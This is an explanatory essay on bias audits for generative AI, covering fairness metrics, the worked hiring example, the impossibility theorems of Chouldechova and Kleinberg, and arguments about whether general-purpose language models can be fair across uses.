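# Whether Bias Testing and Mitigation Remain Possible for Generative AI

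## What is a bias audit, and what does generative AI change about it?

A bias audit measures how a system's outputs differ between groups of people and judges the differences against a stated standard. The practice developed for software that makes or supports one kind of decision, such as whether to interview an applicant, grant a loan or release a defendant before trial. An auditor collects the decisions, groups the people by a sensitive attribute and compares the results. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or age, on which unequal treatment is suspect. If the gap is too wide, the operator can try mitigation, meaning any change to data, training, prompts, model internals or outputs intended to reduce bias.

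Generative AI systems produce text, images and other content, and only sometimes a decision. Many run on general-purpose models, which companies offer for many tasks rather than build for one decision. Several researchers now argue that nobody can certify such a system as fair, test it reliably, check it from outside or rid it of bias. These are four different claims, though people often treat them as one. An example of an audit that works shows most clearly what could be lost if they are right.

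### A hiring audit, worked through

Suppose an employer uses software to choose whom to interview, and 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Suppose also, generously, that someone later finds out which of the 200 were qualified, meaning they would have done the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 48 | 32 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Unqualified, selected | 8 | 12 |
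| Unqualified, rejected | 32 | 48 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |
| All selected | 56 | 44 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome the software predicts, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The selection rates are 56% and 44%.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable outcome at the same rate: P(selected | A) = P(selected | B). The software does not meet this standard. Its fairness gap, the measured difference between groups on the auditor's chosen statistic, is 12 percentage points.

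American practice has long used a looser test, the four-fifths rule, which flags a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Here the ratio is 44 ÷ 56, or 78.6%, so the rule flags the software, but one more interview for group B would raise the ratio to 45 ÷ 56, or 80.4%, which passes. The threshold comes from 1978 guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, still had in the federal code as of 2024 (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, a smaller difference can still count against an employer if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. A hundred applicants per group is a small number in this sense, because chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 9% of the time even if the software favoured neither group. With 1,000 applicants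 per group and the same selection rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

The rule's legal basis has since weakened. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful, and the federal personnel agency, OPM, then struck references to them from its hiring regulations. The law firm Ogletree reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. The firm added that the statute behind them remains in force. Under that statute, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it produces unjustified disparities. The rule's arithmetic is still worth knowing because so much auditing uses it.

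Selection rates take no account of who was qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard that does. Equalized odds requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Among qualified applicants, the software selected 48 of 60 in group A and 32 of 40 in group B, which is 80% both times. Among the unqualified it selected 8 of 40 and 12 of 60, or 20% both times. So it satisfies equalized odds exactly. (A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the qualified.)

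Calibration requires that a given score or positive prediction be equally likely to be correct in every group. Of the 56 people the software selected from group A, 48 (86%) were qualified, compared with 32 of the 44 (73%) it selected from group B. The software fails this standard, and a hiring manager who noticed might start to trust its recommendations less for group B.

The same 200 decisions therefore fail demographic parity and calibration, satisfy equalized odds, and miss the four-fifths threshold by one interview. Careless engineering does not explain this, because flawless software would do worse on the four-fifths rule than the imperfect software did. It would select all 60 qualified people in group A and all 40 in group B, for a ratio of 67%. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfectly accurate prediction.

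They also think it permits too much. The employer could reach equal rates by interviewing 12 more of group B's 56 rejected applicants, 48 of whom are unqualified. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm keeps the rates equal but deliberately picks the wrong members of a disadvantaged group, possibly to discredit the group.

Equalized odds and calibration have their own practical weakness because they require data on who was qualified. Employers almost never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and supervisors' ratings of the people hired may reflect the bias under investigation. Selection rates don't require this information, which is a good part of their appeal to lawmakers, including those behind New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

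None of these calculations required looking inside the software. Hardt and colleagues call such standards oblivious because they depend only on how the true outcome, the prediction and the group occur together. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, an auditor can check them using just the eight counts in the first four rows of the table. But two systems with different inner workings can produce identical counts, even if most people would call one fair and the other unfair, and no oblivious test can distinguish them. Mitigation can also leave the trained system unchanged. Hardt and colleagues showed how to equalise a scoring system's error rates by giving each group its own cut-off score and sometimes deciding borderline cases at random.

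### Standards beyond the group table

Group fairness standards, which include all those above, require some statistic of a system's decisions to be equal across groups. Other standards concern how the system treats individuals or what information it may use.

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, means treating similar people similarly. Someone first has to specify a distance d(x, y) between any two people for the task at hand. The chances of each outcome that the system gives x and y may then differ by no more than d(x, y). *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies the idea to hiring. It measures the experience part of the distance by dividing the difference between two applicants' experience by the largest such difference in the data. If experience were all that mattered and the largest difference were 20 years, applicants with eight and ten years of experience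 would be 0.1 apart, and their chances of an interview could differ by at most ten percentage points. The hard part is agreeing on the distance, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. They imagine a regulator imposing one or a civil rights organisation proposing one.

Counterfactual fairness holds when a person would have received the same output had their sensitive attribute been different. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that testing this rigorously requires a causal model, an explicit account of what the attribute influences. Auditors often use a simpler method, the paired-prompt test, which changes only the cue to a sensitive attribute, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the outputs. Its result can differ from that of a counterfactual test because, had the applicant been of another race or sex, the schools and jobs on the résumé might also have been different.

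Fairness through unawareness withholds the sensitive attribute from the system. It is popular but weak, because other facts can reveal the attribute, as when a postcode stands in for ethnicity. Fair representations are a more ambitious way to withhold the attribute. A first step re-encodes each person's data to keep as much useful information as possible while preventing anyone from recovering the attribute from it.

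### Two kinds of harm

The hiring example concerns a harm of allocation, meaning harm from decisions about who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Discrimination law developed around such decisions, and group fairness calculations fit them well because each person gets a yes or no.

A harm of representation lies in how a system portrays people. It includes stereotypes, demeaning language, and erasure, where a group fails to appear at all. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of image generators that include far fewer women when asked for a doctor or a lawyer. There are no applicants in this case, so an auditor has no selection rate to compute. The auditor can count the women in a thousand pictures of doctors but must then decide what the count should have been. The benchmark could be half, or it could be the actual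 share of women among doctors, which varies by country and year.

One kind of harm can lead to the other. A summary that makes an applicant sound less capable is a harmful portrayal, and it may also keep that applicant from getting an interview.

### How a language model produces its output

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, the software repeatedly runs the model, picks a token and adds it to the text.

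Developers build such a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch adjust its numerical parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Nothing in this stage resembles a table of applicants. The model stores what it learns about nurses, immigrants or people called Jamal in the same parameters as what it learns about grammar.

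A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and then, commonly, on human feedback. People see two replies to the same prompt (the text a user supplies) and mark the better one. In the classic version, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Newer methods skip the second model or replace some of the human judges with an AI. Developers do much of their work against offensive output at this stage. The preferences of the judges, and of whoever wrote their instructions, also enter the system at this stage.

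The output varies because the software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose that after "The candidate is" the model gives "experienced" 60%, "dedicated" 30% and "friendly" 10%. Three runs can give three different sentences, and since each word affects the probabilities of those that follow, the paragraphs can drift far apart. A setting called temperature (T) controls the spread. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the three words get about 78%, 20% and 2%; at T = 2, about 47%, 33% and 19%. If "friendly" turns up suspiciously often for women, auditors testing at the low setting will rarely see it, while users at the high setting will see it about one time in five.

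### What the old audit took for granted

The hiring audit relied on unstated conditions: it covered one task, and that task determined what counted as the favourable outcome. A general-purpose model may summarise résumés for one customer, draft bedtime stories for another and answer a third's questions about chest pain. For some of these tasks, such as drafting a bedtime story, it is not obvious what would count as a favourable outcome.

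The audit in the example also had a known population. Its base rates and selection rates were shares of 200 particular applicants. A chatbot's users change over time, and the company mostly does not know their race or religion. The people described in its outputs may be someone other than the users, or fictional. An auditor who writes a thousand test prompts has in effect invented a population, and the results hold only for that population.

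Generative AI also changes the inputs. Older systems typically took structured data, with a column for each fact, so an auditor could delete the column for sex or vary it while holding the rest constant. Free text has no such column, and a person's sex may come through in a first name, a pronoun, or a mention that they captain a women's rugby team. Conversations are harder still to audit because each message depends on the ones before it, and Zollo and colleagues point out that test settings cannot easily recreate such exchanges.

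Hiring decisions were easy to score because everyone got one of the same two answers, "interview" or "reject", while two summaries of a résumé can differ in any number of ways. Zollo and colleagues had models summarize identical résumés under different names, and had another language model play the hiring manager. In one pair, the summary for "John Harris" was 1,009 characters long and the one for "Diego Hernandez" was 733. Hernandez's summary scored higher on ROUGE, a common automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, at 0.42 against 0.33. But Harris's was warmer in tone and credited him with more, and the simulated manager interviewed Harris and rejected Hernandez. A single pair with a simulated manager is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an auditor using a respectable score can misidentify which candidate was treated worse.

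Conventional auditors also assumed a fixed system, in which the software they tested in March was the same software used to reject people in June. Users of generative AI interact with a served system, which combines the model with its system prompt (standing instructions from the company that deploys it), filters, refusal rules and settings. The provider can change any of these at any time without telling anyone.

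Before generative AI, the operator also controlled the system. An employer with a scoring tool could correct its cut-off, and nobody else could change it. Control is now divided. The provider holds the model but does not choose its uses. The employer chooses the use but cannot alter the model itself if it rents it over the internet. Users may be able to raise the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, and anyone who can download a model can retrain it on new examples. Zollo and colleagues count such changes after release among the main obstacles to testing.

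How many of these conditions generative AI removes depends largely on what the model is used for. If a company has a language model read résumés and answer only yes or no, the auditor again has one task, a known pool of applicants and a countable output. Zollo and colleagues note that existing discrimination law applies directly in that case. The auditor can draw up the table of eight counts as before, and the main concerns are that the inputs are free text and that the provider may swap the model.

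### Four claims that need separate evidence

The sceptical literature contains four claims:

1. No general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses.
2. Bias tests do not measure reliably.
3. Outsiders cannot verify a provider's system.
4. Nobody can remove the bias from a model.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) defends the claim that no single model can be fair across all uses. Supporting that claim requires an argument or proof that different uses and populations impose requirements no single model can meet at once. Examples of biased outputs, however many, would not establish it, since the next model might do better. Even if true, the claim would not count against a finding that one model treats one employer's applicants fairly.

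Researchers can check whether a bias test is reliable by repeating it, rewording it or swapping one reasonable method for another, and seeing whether the results change. Zollo and colleagues, for instance, found that their ranking of four chatbots for bias against women depended on which language model had written the hostile questions. This is evidence that the test is unreliable, but it does not show whether the chatbots are biased or whether a better test would settle the ranking.

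Verification depends on the auditor's access and the provider's incentives. Outside auditors commonly have black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see inside the model. Even if the test were perfect, a provider that recognised the auditor's questions could answer them with a more careful model than the one its customers get. The relevant evidence is therefore about what a dishonest provider could hide and how an auditor could catch it. A provider testing its own system does not have this problem.

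Testing the claim about removal requires experiments that measure the bias, apply a mitigation, measure the bias again, and look for places where it might remain undetected. The conclusion also depends on whether "remove" means reducing a fairness gap to zero everywhere or reducing it enough, in one use, to meet a stated standard. A mitigation can meet that standard without eliminating the gap everywhere.

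All four claims are also hard to defend together in their strongest form, because researchers need a test that detects bias to show that it persists after mitigation. If no bias test is reliable, the experiments showing that mitigation fails are unreliable too.

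## What do the mathematical impossibility theorems rule out?

The hiring software in the worked example satisfied equalized odds but failed calibration. No tuning could have made it satisfy both while it still wrongly selected anyone, because the two groups had different base rates. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups, and both calculations were correct.

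### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explained the dispute with one equation that relates four quantities within a single group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that has the outcome. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people the tool flags who have the outcome. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without it whom the tool flags.

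In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool finds all of them except the fraction FNR. The number of true positives is therefore

TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

PPV is TP ÷ (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Solving for FP gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The group contains (1 − p)N people without the outcome. Dividing FP by that number gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

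The derivation doesn't depend on how the tool works. Once PPV and FNR are fixed, the base rate determines the false positive rate. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 20% in two groups of 700 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. Its false positive rate is then about 34% in the first group and 15% in the second.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 350 | 210 |
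| Correctly flagged | 280 | 168 |
| People without the outcome | 350 | 490 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 72 |
| PPV | 280 ÷ 400 = 70% | 168 ÷ 240 = 70% |
| FPR | 120 ÷ 350 = 34% | 72 ÷ 490 = 15% |

People without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be falsely flagged in the first group as in the second. An engineer can equalize the false positive rates only by letting the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ between the groups instead.

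In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal FNR would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica reported a wider gap, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. The equation takes the base rates as given, but "reoffending" in such data usually means a new arrest, so the difference in base rates may partly reflect whom the police arrest.

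In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for tools that output a probability. They required calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people in either group who score 0.3 have the outcome. They also required the two groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome, and the same average among people without it.

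Their proof is short. Calibration implies that a group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y the average of those with it, then

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Both groups must have the same x and y. With base rates of 60% and 40%, x must equal both 1.5 × (1 − y) and 0.67 × (1 − y). This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

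So one exception is perfect prediction, and the other is equal base rates, which make the two equations identical. Equal base rates only make it possible to meet all three conditions. The example that Kleinberg and colleagues give is a tool that assigns everybody the same score, which passes and is useless. (Chouldechova's equation alone has a further loophole. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, even if it misses a fifth of the true cases. Kleinberg and colleagues close this loophole by requiring calibration for the people it does not flag as well.)

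Neither proof depends on prejudice in the tool or its makers. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test for it must violate at least one of the three conditions.

Even perfect prediction does not produce demographic parity when base rates differ, as the flawless hiring software showed. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the error that demographic parity requires. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates, which is 20 percentage points in the hiring example.

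### One rule in two cities

The theorems above hold the population fixed. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when the population changes. They were responding to the hope that a regulator could re-encode people's data once, as a "fair representation", and that any decision rule built on the encoded data, for any purpose, would be fair.

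They refuted this for demographic parity in a few lines. If a rule accepts some people and rejects others, then however people are divided into two groups, someone in one group gets the opposite answer from someone in the other. If the first group contains both accepted and rejected people, every member of the second group gets the opposite answer from someone in the first. If everyone in the first group gets the same answer, someone in the second must get the other one. In a population where half the people resemble the accepted person and the other half resemble the rejected one, the rule accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other.

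In a less extreme case, a lender approves anyone who has been in their current job for at least three years. In the first city, 60% of applicants from each group meet the condition, so the approval rates are equal. In the second city, a factory that employed mostly group B closed last year, and its workers have had to start new jobs elsewhere. There, 70% of group A's applicants qualify and 20% of group B's. The same rule therefore produces a fairness gap of zero in the first city and 50 percentage points in the second. An auditor who passed the rule in the first city made no mistake, but the result does not carry over to the second.

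Equalized odds can fail even when the population stays the same and only the task changes. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictors for two different tasks and guarantees equalized odds for every rule built on it. Then the perfect predictor for each task must also satisfy equalized odds when used for the other. Lechner and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the two groups have equal base rates on both tasks.

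These worst-case results prove that a bad population exists, but not that a lender will ever meet it, and small changes in who applies may produce only small changes in the gap. Lechner and colleagues also explain why so many earlier papers reported success. The designers in those papers had access to the population on which they would later judge fairness, which makes it possible to guarantee demographic parity. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees on several standards at once for tasks unknown in advance, and exact ones when base rates are equal. But the two-city argument applies to any rule that treats people differently, so no such guarantee can cover every possible population.

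The provider of a general-purpose model has a harder problem than an employer, which can find out who applies for its jobs. The provider cannot list every population its model will be used on, and it cannot assume that individually fair components will stay fair when combined.

### How much a small tolerance buys

Exact equality is an odd requirement for real data, because chance alone will usually keep two rates from matching. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked what becomes possible if auditors accept small differences.

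Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%. If both have a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 20%, their false positive rates are 34% and 23%, 11 points apart. If instead the first group has a PPV of 72.5% and an FNR of 22.5%, and the second has a PPV of 67.5% and an FNR of 17.5%, the false positive rates become 29% and 26%, and none of the three measures differs by more than five points between the groups.

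Bell and colleagues used a computer to count such combinations. With no tolerance, they found solutions only where the base rates were equal. With a tolerance of five points, they found many wherever the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then examined five real datasets, covering school results in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh, and American census data. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a sensitive attribute, they searched for a list of people to select that would keep PPV and both error rates close across groups. They found such a list for 29 of the pairings.

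Base rates near 50% made the search easier. In the Ukrainian data on German exams, 27% of rural pupils and 9% of urban pupils had the outcome, and no list worked. In American data on commuting times, the largest gap between racial groups was wider, at 21 points, but the rates were closer to 50%, and lists containing anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people worked.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the search program had access to everyone's true outcome when it chose. Bell and colleagues showed that acceptable lists exist, but a lender needs a model that can find one from application forms, before anybody has repaid or defaulted. The paper leaves open how to build such a model.

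Some of the other work that Dai and Xiao review examines how much performance a model loses by meeting one fairness standard. In several public-policy tasks, for example, Rodolfa and colleagues equalised the share of true cases that a model found in each group, with almost no loss of precision. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that a model can meet two conflicting standards at once.

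Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the conflict survives approximation, which seems to contradict Bell and colleagues. Their second theorem concerns tools that meet the three conditions to within a proportion ε. For any such tool, either the base rates must lie within f(ε) of each other or the predictions must be within f(ε) of perfect, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

At a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32. The theorem then excludes only cases in which the base rates differ by more than 32 points and, in at least one group, people with the outcome score below 0.68 on average. Bell and colleagues mostly studied much smaller base-rate gaps, so the theorem leaves them plenty of room. At a tolerance of 1%, f falls to about 0.11 and the theorem starts to bite. (The comparison is rough, since Kleinberg and colleagues define tolerance as a proportion and Bell and colleagues define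 it in percentage points.)

Whether the standards conflict in practice therefore depends mainly on how large the tolerance is relative to the base-rate gap and how accurate the predictions are. In the table with base rates of 50% and 30%, raising the PPV from 70% to 90% would shrink the gap in false positive rates from about 20 points to about 5. Dividing people into finer groups can make conflict more likely, because Bell and colleagues show that the largest base-rate gap stays the same or grows when an auditor splits groups by race and sex together.

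The choice of tolerance also needs justification, because a tolerance that looks modest for common errors can be very generous for rare ones. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of one group and 6% of another meets a five-point tolerance, yet it wrongly flags the second group six times as often. For this reason, Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers to compare ratios, as the four-fifths rule does.

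### Satisfying a standard versus measuring a gap

All of these theorems limit what a system can satisfy. None of them shows that a fairness gap cannot be measured, and Chouldechova's equation would have no practical use if nobody could count the rates in it. ProPublica and Northpointe both measured COMPAS. They disagreed about which measurement mattered, and more arithmetic could not have settled that. Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". (Some other theorems do limit measurement, but they concern providers that manipulate the answers they give an auditor.)

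The theorems rule out certifying that an imperfect tool meets every fairness standard when base rates differ, or that a rule that passed in one city will pass everywhere. An auditor can still report that, among last year's applicants, the PPV was 70% in both groups and the false positive rates were 34% and 15%. Dai and Xiao would keep all the conflicting measures in such a report, because each reflects a view of fairness that some people hold, and would let the people who use the measures set acceptable ranges.

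*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the point about certificates to any finite checklist. It treats a fairness criterion as a requirement that some function of people's data have the same average in each group. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the system selects and 0 for everyone else. The paper proves that if the groups' data differ at all, a system that passes every criterion on a finite list still fails some criterion that is not on it. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates. The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow along one direction, and a nonzero arrow can lie at right angles to every direction on the list.

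The theorem limits auditing less than its generality suggests. Any difference between the groups' data counts as a potential failure, so the criterion that fails may be one that few people would consider necessary for fairness, such as equal average commuting distance. Smola and Smola show that, under some assumptions about the data, the largest difference an auditor could miss shrinks as the checklist grows. A long, well-chosen checklist is better evidence of fairness than a short one, though neither proves it.

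### Theorems about generative models

The classical theorems predate today's generative AI and concern predictions about people who truly have or lack some outcome. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out that fictional people in generated content have no true identity or outcome. There is therefore no false positive rate to equalise, and the classical conflict disappears. An auditor still has to choose a target, as with the pictures of doctors. According to the paper, a set of statistics is not justified as the target just because outputs match it.

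Newer theorems cover generators, but each must assume a target or a cost. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that sharpen blurred photographs. One such program, PULSE, had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Here the target comes from the original photograph, because it shows a real person.

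Jalal and colleagues show that two reasonable standards conflict. One requires every group to have the same chance of being reconstructed as itself. The other requires each group's share of the outputs to match its share of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are 80 dogs and 20 cats, and the program gets the species right with probability r for both. On average it produces 80r + 20(1 − r) dogs. The second standard requires 80, which means r must be 1, so only a program that never confuses the species can meet both standards. With 50 of each, any value of r would meet both. When they tested PULSE on data that were 80% dogs, it turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats.

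Jalal and colleagues also found that a program can always satisfy the second standard by drawing an original at random, in proportion to how likely each one is, instead of producing the most likely one. If a certain blur comes from a dog two times in three, the program outputs a dog two times in three. This works however the population is divided into groups, which is not true of the first standard. If a blurred South Asian face comes back as an East Asian one, the result is a success when the category is "Asian" and an error when the categories are narrower. They prove that no program can equalise success under both groupings when the blur hides the difference between South Asian and East Asian faces. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) still uses their conflicting standards as measurements.

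*Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) bases its target for group representation on the training data. In its idealised setting, a generator sees an endless stream of valid examples, such as animal pictures, and must eventually produce only new valid ones. At every step, each group's share of the output must also stay close to its share of the examples so far. If a third of the pictures show cats, a third dogs and a third rabbits, each animal must make up about a third of the output.

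The main results show that a suitable generator exists for any finite number of separate groups, provided the possible sets of valid examples can be put in a numbered list. The impossibility result concerns computation. No generator succeeds in every case if it can learn only through a finite number of yes-or-no queries at each step about whether an item is valid or belongs to a group. Such queries are enough without the requirement on group shares. The standard is modest, since a generator trained on pictures of engineers, 90% of them men, passes if 90% of the engineers it produces are men.

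*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) shows that a generator can match the required group proportions exactly and still model one group much less accurately than another. For example, half the generated faces might be women's, as intended, but those faces might be less realistic or less varied than the men's.

Than's first theorem is the broadest, because it covers any task in which each output has a non-negative loss and even the best system has some loss. Suppose a translation system serves two dialects with equal numbers of users, and the lowest achievable losses are 10 for one dialect and 2 for the other. The best system averages 6. If the losses must be equal, the average cannot fall below 10, because the first dialect's loss cannot go any lower. Equality then requires translating the second dialect worse. Than concludes that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair", which is too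 strong in general. If both dialects had a lowest achievable loss of 6, the best system could also treat them equally.

Applying Than's theorem to a chatbot requires assigning a penalty to every reply. This is feasible for translation, where people can count mistakes. For bedtime stories, someone would have to decide how much to penalize another story with a boy as the hero.

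## Can a general-purpose language model be fair across all its uses?

The theorems about classifiers and image generators don't cover most of what a chatbot does. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* is the best-known argument that tries to cover all of it, though it argues in prose rather than by formal proof. Anthis and colleagues asked whether a general-purpose model could meet each of the main fairness standards. They concluded that fairness, "even on a single nontrivial metric, is intractable" for such a model. This claim is stronger than the classical theorems, which show only that an imperfect system can't meet several standards at once. They also think better measurement would not solve the problem, because it comes from the number of populations, uses and sensitive attributes that one model has to handle.

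The steps of the argument vary a good deal in strength.

### Unawareness

Keeping a language model unaware of sensitive attributes would mean editing the training text itself, because free text has no gender column to delete. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so found a trip to South America easy. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Other traces are even harder to remove. Spanish and German nouns have genders, people of lower status tend to say "I" more often, and if native language counts as sensitive, a developer would have to throw out whole languages. Models are also good at guessing such attributes. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily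 inferred personal characteristics from Reddit profiles.

This argument is convincing about training data, but unawareness is usually a rule about the input a model gets when it makes a decision. An employer can still satisfy that rule by stripping names and pronouns from résumés before a model reads them, however much the model learned about gender in training. Stripping them would not make the outcome fair, because the résumé would still list the women's rugby team, and the model could infer the applicant's gender from that.

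So it matters whether unawareness was a useful standard of fairness. Companies rely on it. When married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs replied that it did not base decisions on gender. Researchers have long considered it a weak standard, and an early version of the Anthis paper said that the fairness literature often uses it as a "strawman".

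Unawareness of group membership is the wrong standard for some questions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer is mistaken. They wrote 16,000 questions, across eight scenarios, to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should, and tried them on ten models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem*, an article about the study, two of the models that looked fairest on popular benchmarks scored close to a perfect 1 there but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. Common debiasing methods made the results worse. If a good model must sometimes take sex or religion into account, proving that it cannot be unaware of them does little to show that it cannot be fair.

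### Fairness to the people who wrote the content

Researchers who study search engines and recommender systems ask whether a system is fair to its users, the people it portrays and the producers whose content it recommends. For producers, the usual standard is a fair share of exposure. Anthis and colleagues think this standard still works when somebody asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, because the shops it names may get customers. It stops working when somebody asks how coffee beans are roasted, because the chatbot answers from what it learned in training and the websites that explained roasting may get no visitors.

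Producers then have equal exposure because none of them gets any. That is a good reason to stop measuring exposure in such cases, but it does not show that a provider cannot treat producers fairly. A standard based on payment or credit could still apply, and the exposure standard applies again whenever a chatbot links to its sources. Anthis and colleagues suggest treating the model's owner as another party, one that takes value from the producers. That is a serious complaint, though it concerns who gets paid more than bias between groups of people.

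### The missing population

Group fairness requires a population, and Anthis and colleagues argue that it is unclear what that would be for a language model. They build on Lechner and colleagues' proof that no useful rule can be fair in every population. In their example, a user lists some facts about a defendant and asks a chatbot to predict whether that person will reoffend. A conventional tool would have learned from a table of defendants, but a chatbot learns mostly from text that is not a table of people.

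Many uses of a general-purpose model have a population, though the model itself does not. In the hiring audit, the population was the applicants, and the auditor did not need to know whose records had trained the software. If a county used a chatbot to assess its defendants, those defendants would be the population. It would therefore be odd to look for the population in the training data.

A provider can also look at who uses its product. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, did this at OpenAI with millions of ChatGPT conversations. They took the first message of a real chat, generated replies as if the user had a different name, and used a second language model to judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. They used only the first message because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. Across random English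 prompts, the second model flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs. For story-writing requests to an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was above 2%.

Those two figures show why an overall average is poor evidence that a model is fair in every use. If stories made up 2% of requests, and 2% of those stories were stereotyped but no other responses were, the overall rate would be 0.04%. Eloundou and colleagues therefore divided the chats into 66 common tasks, but these covered only about a third of prompts.

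The logs do supply a population, and a much better one than a thousand prompts an auditor made up, but it includes only users, not the applicant whose résumé somebody pastes into the chat. A first name is also a rough guide to race, and the judge agreed less well with human raters about racial stereotypes than about gender. Outsiders cannot repeat the study because the chats are private. Anthis and colleagues themselves ask companies to share more information about real usage, so they evidently think it would help.

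Individual fairness also depends on the task, because a measure of similarity that suits job applicants will not suit patients or characters in a story. Counterfactual fairness depends on what a person's sex influences, which differs between tasks too. These questions were already hard to settle for a single task, and a general-purpose model requires settling them for many.

The relevant groups can also change with the use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined whether companion chatbots respond differently to different users. With GPT-4.1, users who felt strongly bonded to the chatbot got more warmth and less advice when they sought help, while differences between demographic groups were smaller. An audit limited to the usual categories of race, sex and age would have missed the larger effect.

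### An attribute that one use needs and another should ignore

A bank may want gender kept out of its lending decisions. Someone drafting an email about how men and women behave in their office needs a model that understands gender, and a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Anthis and colleagues conclude that removing an attribute for one use can damage another, and that removing every attribute that might be sensitive somewhere would leave the model nearly useless. A developer would have to change how the model handles gender in lending and nowhere else, which they consider infeasible with current methods. (They add that some early attempts at removal mostly hid the bias, as Gonen and Goldberg found.)

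The conflict is real, but it matters only if the developer has to fix the problem inside the model that everyone shares. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The software runs each case through the model several times with the sensitive attributes changed, compares the answers, and corrects predictions that appear unfair. This improved Llama 3's fairness by up to 27 percentage points on a yes-or-no task about criminal reoffending. A bank could do something similar without affecting people who use the same model for email. The method would be much harder to apply to a long written answer, where there is no single prediction to correct.

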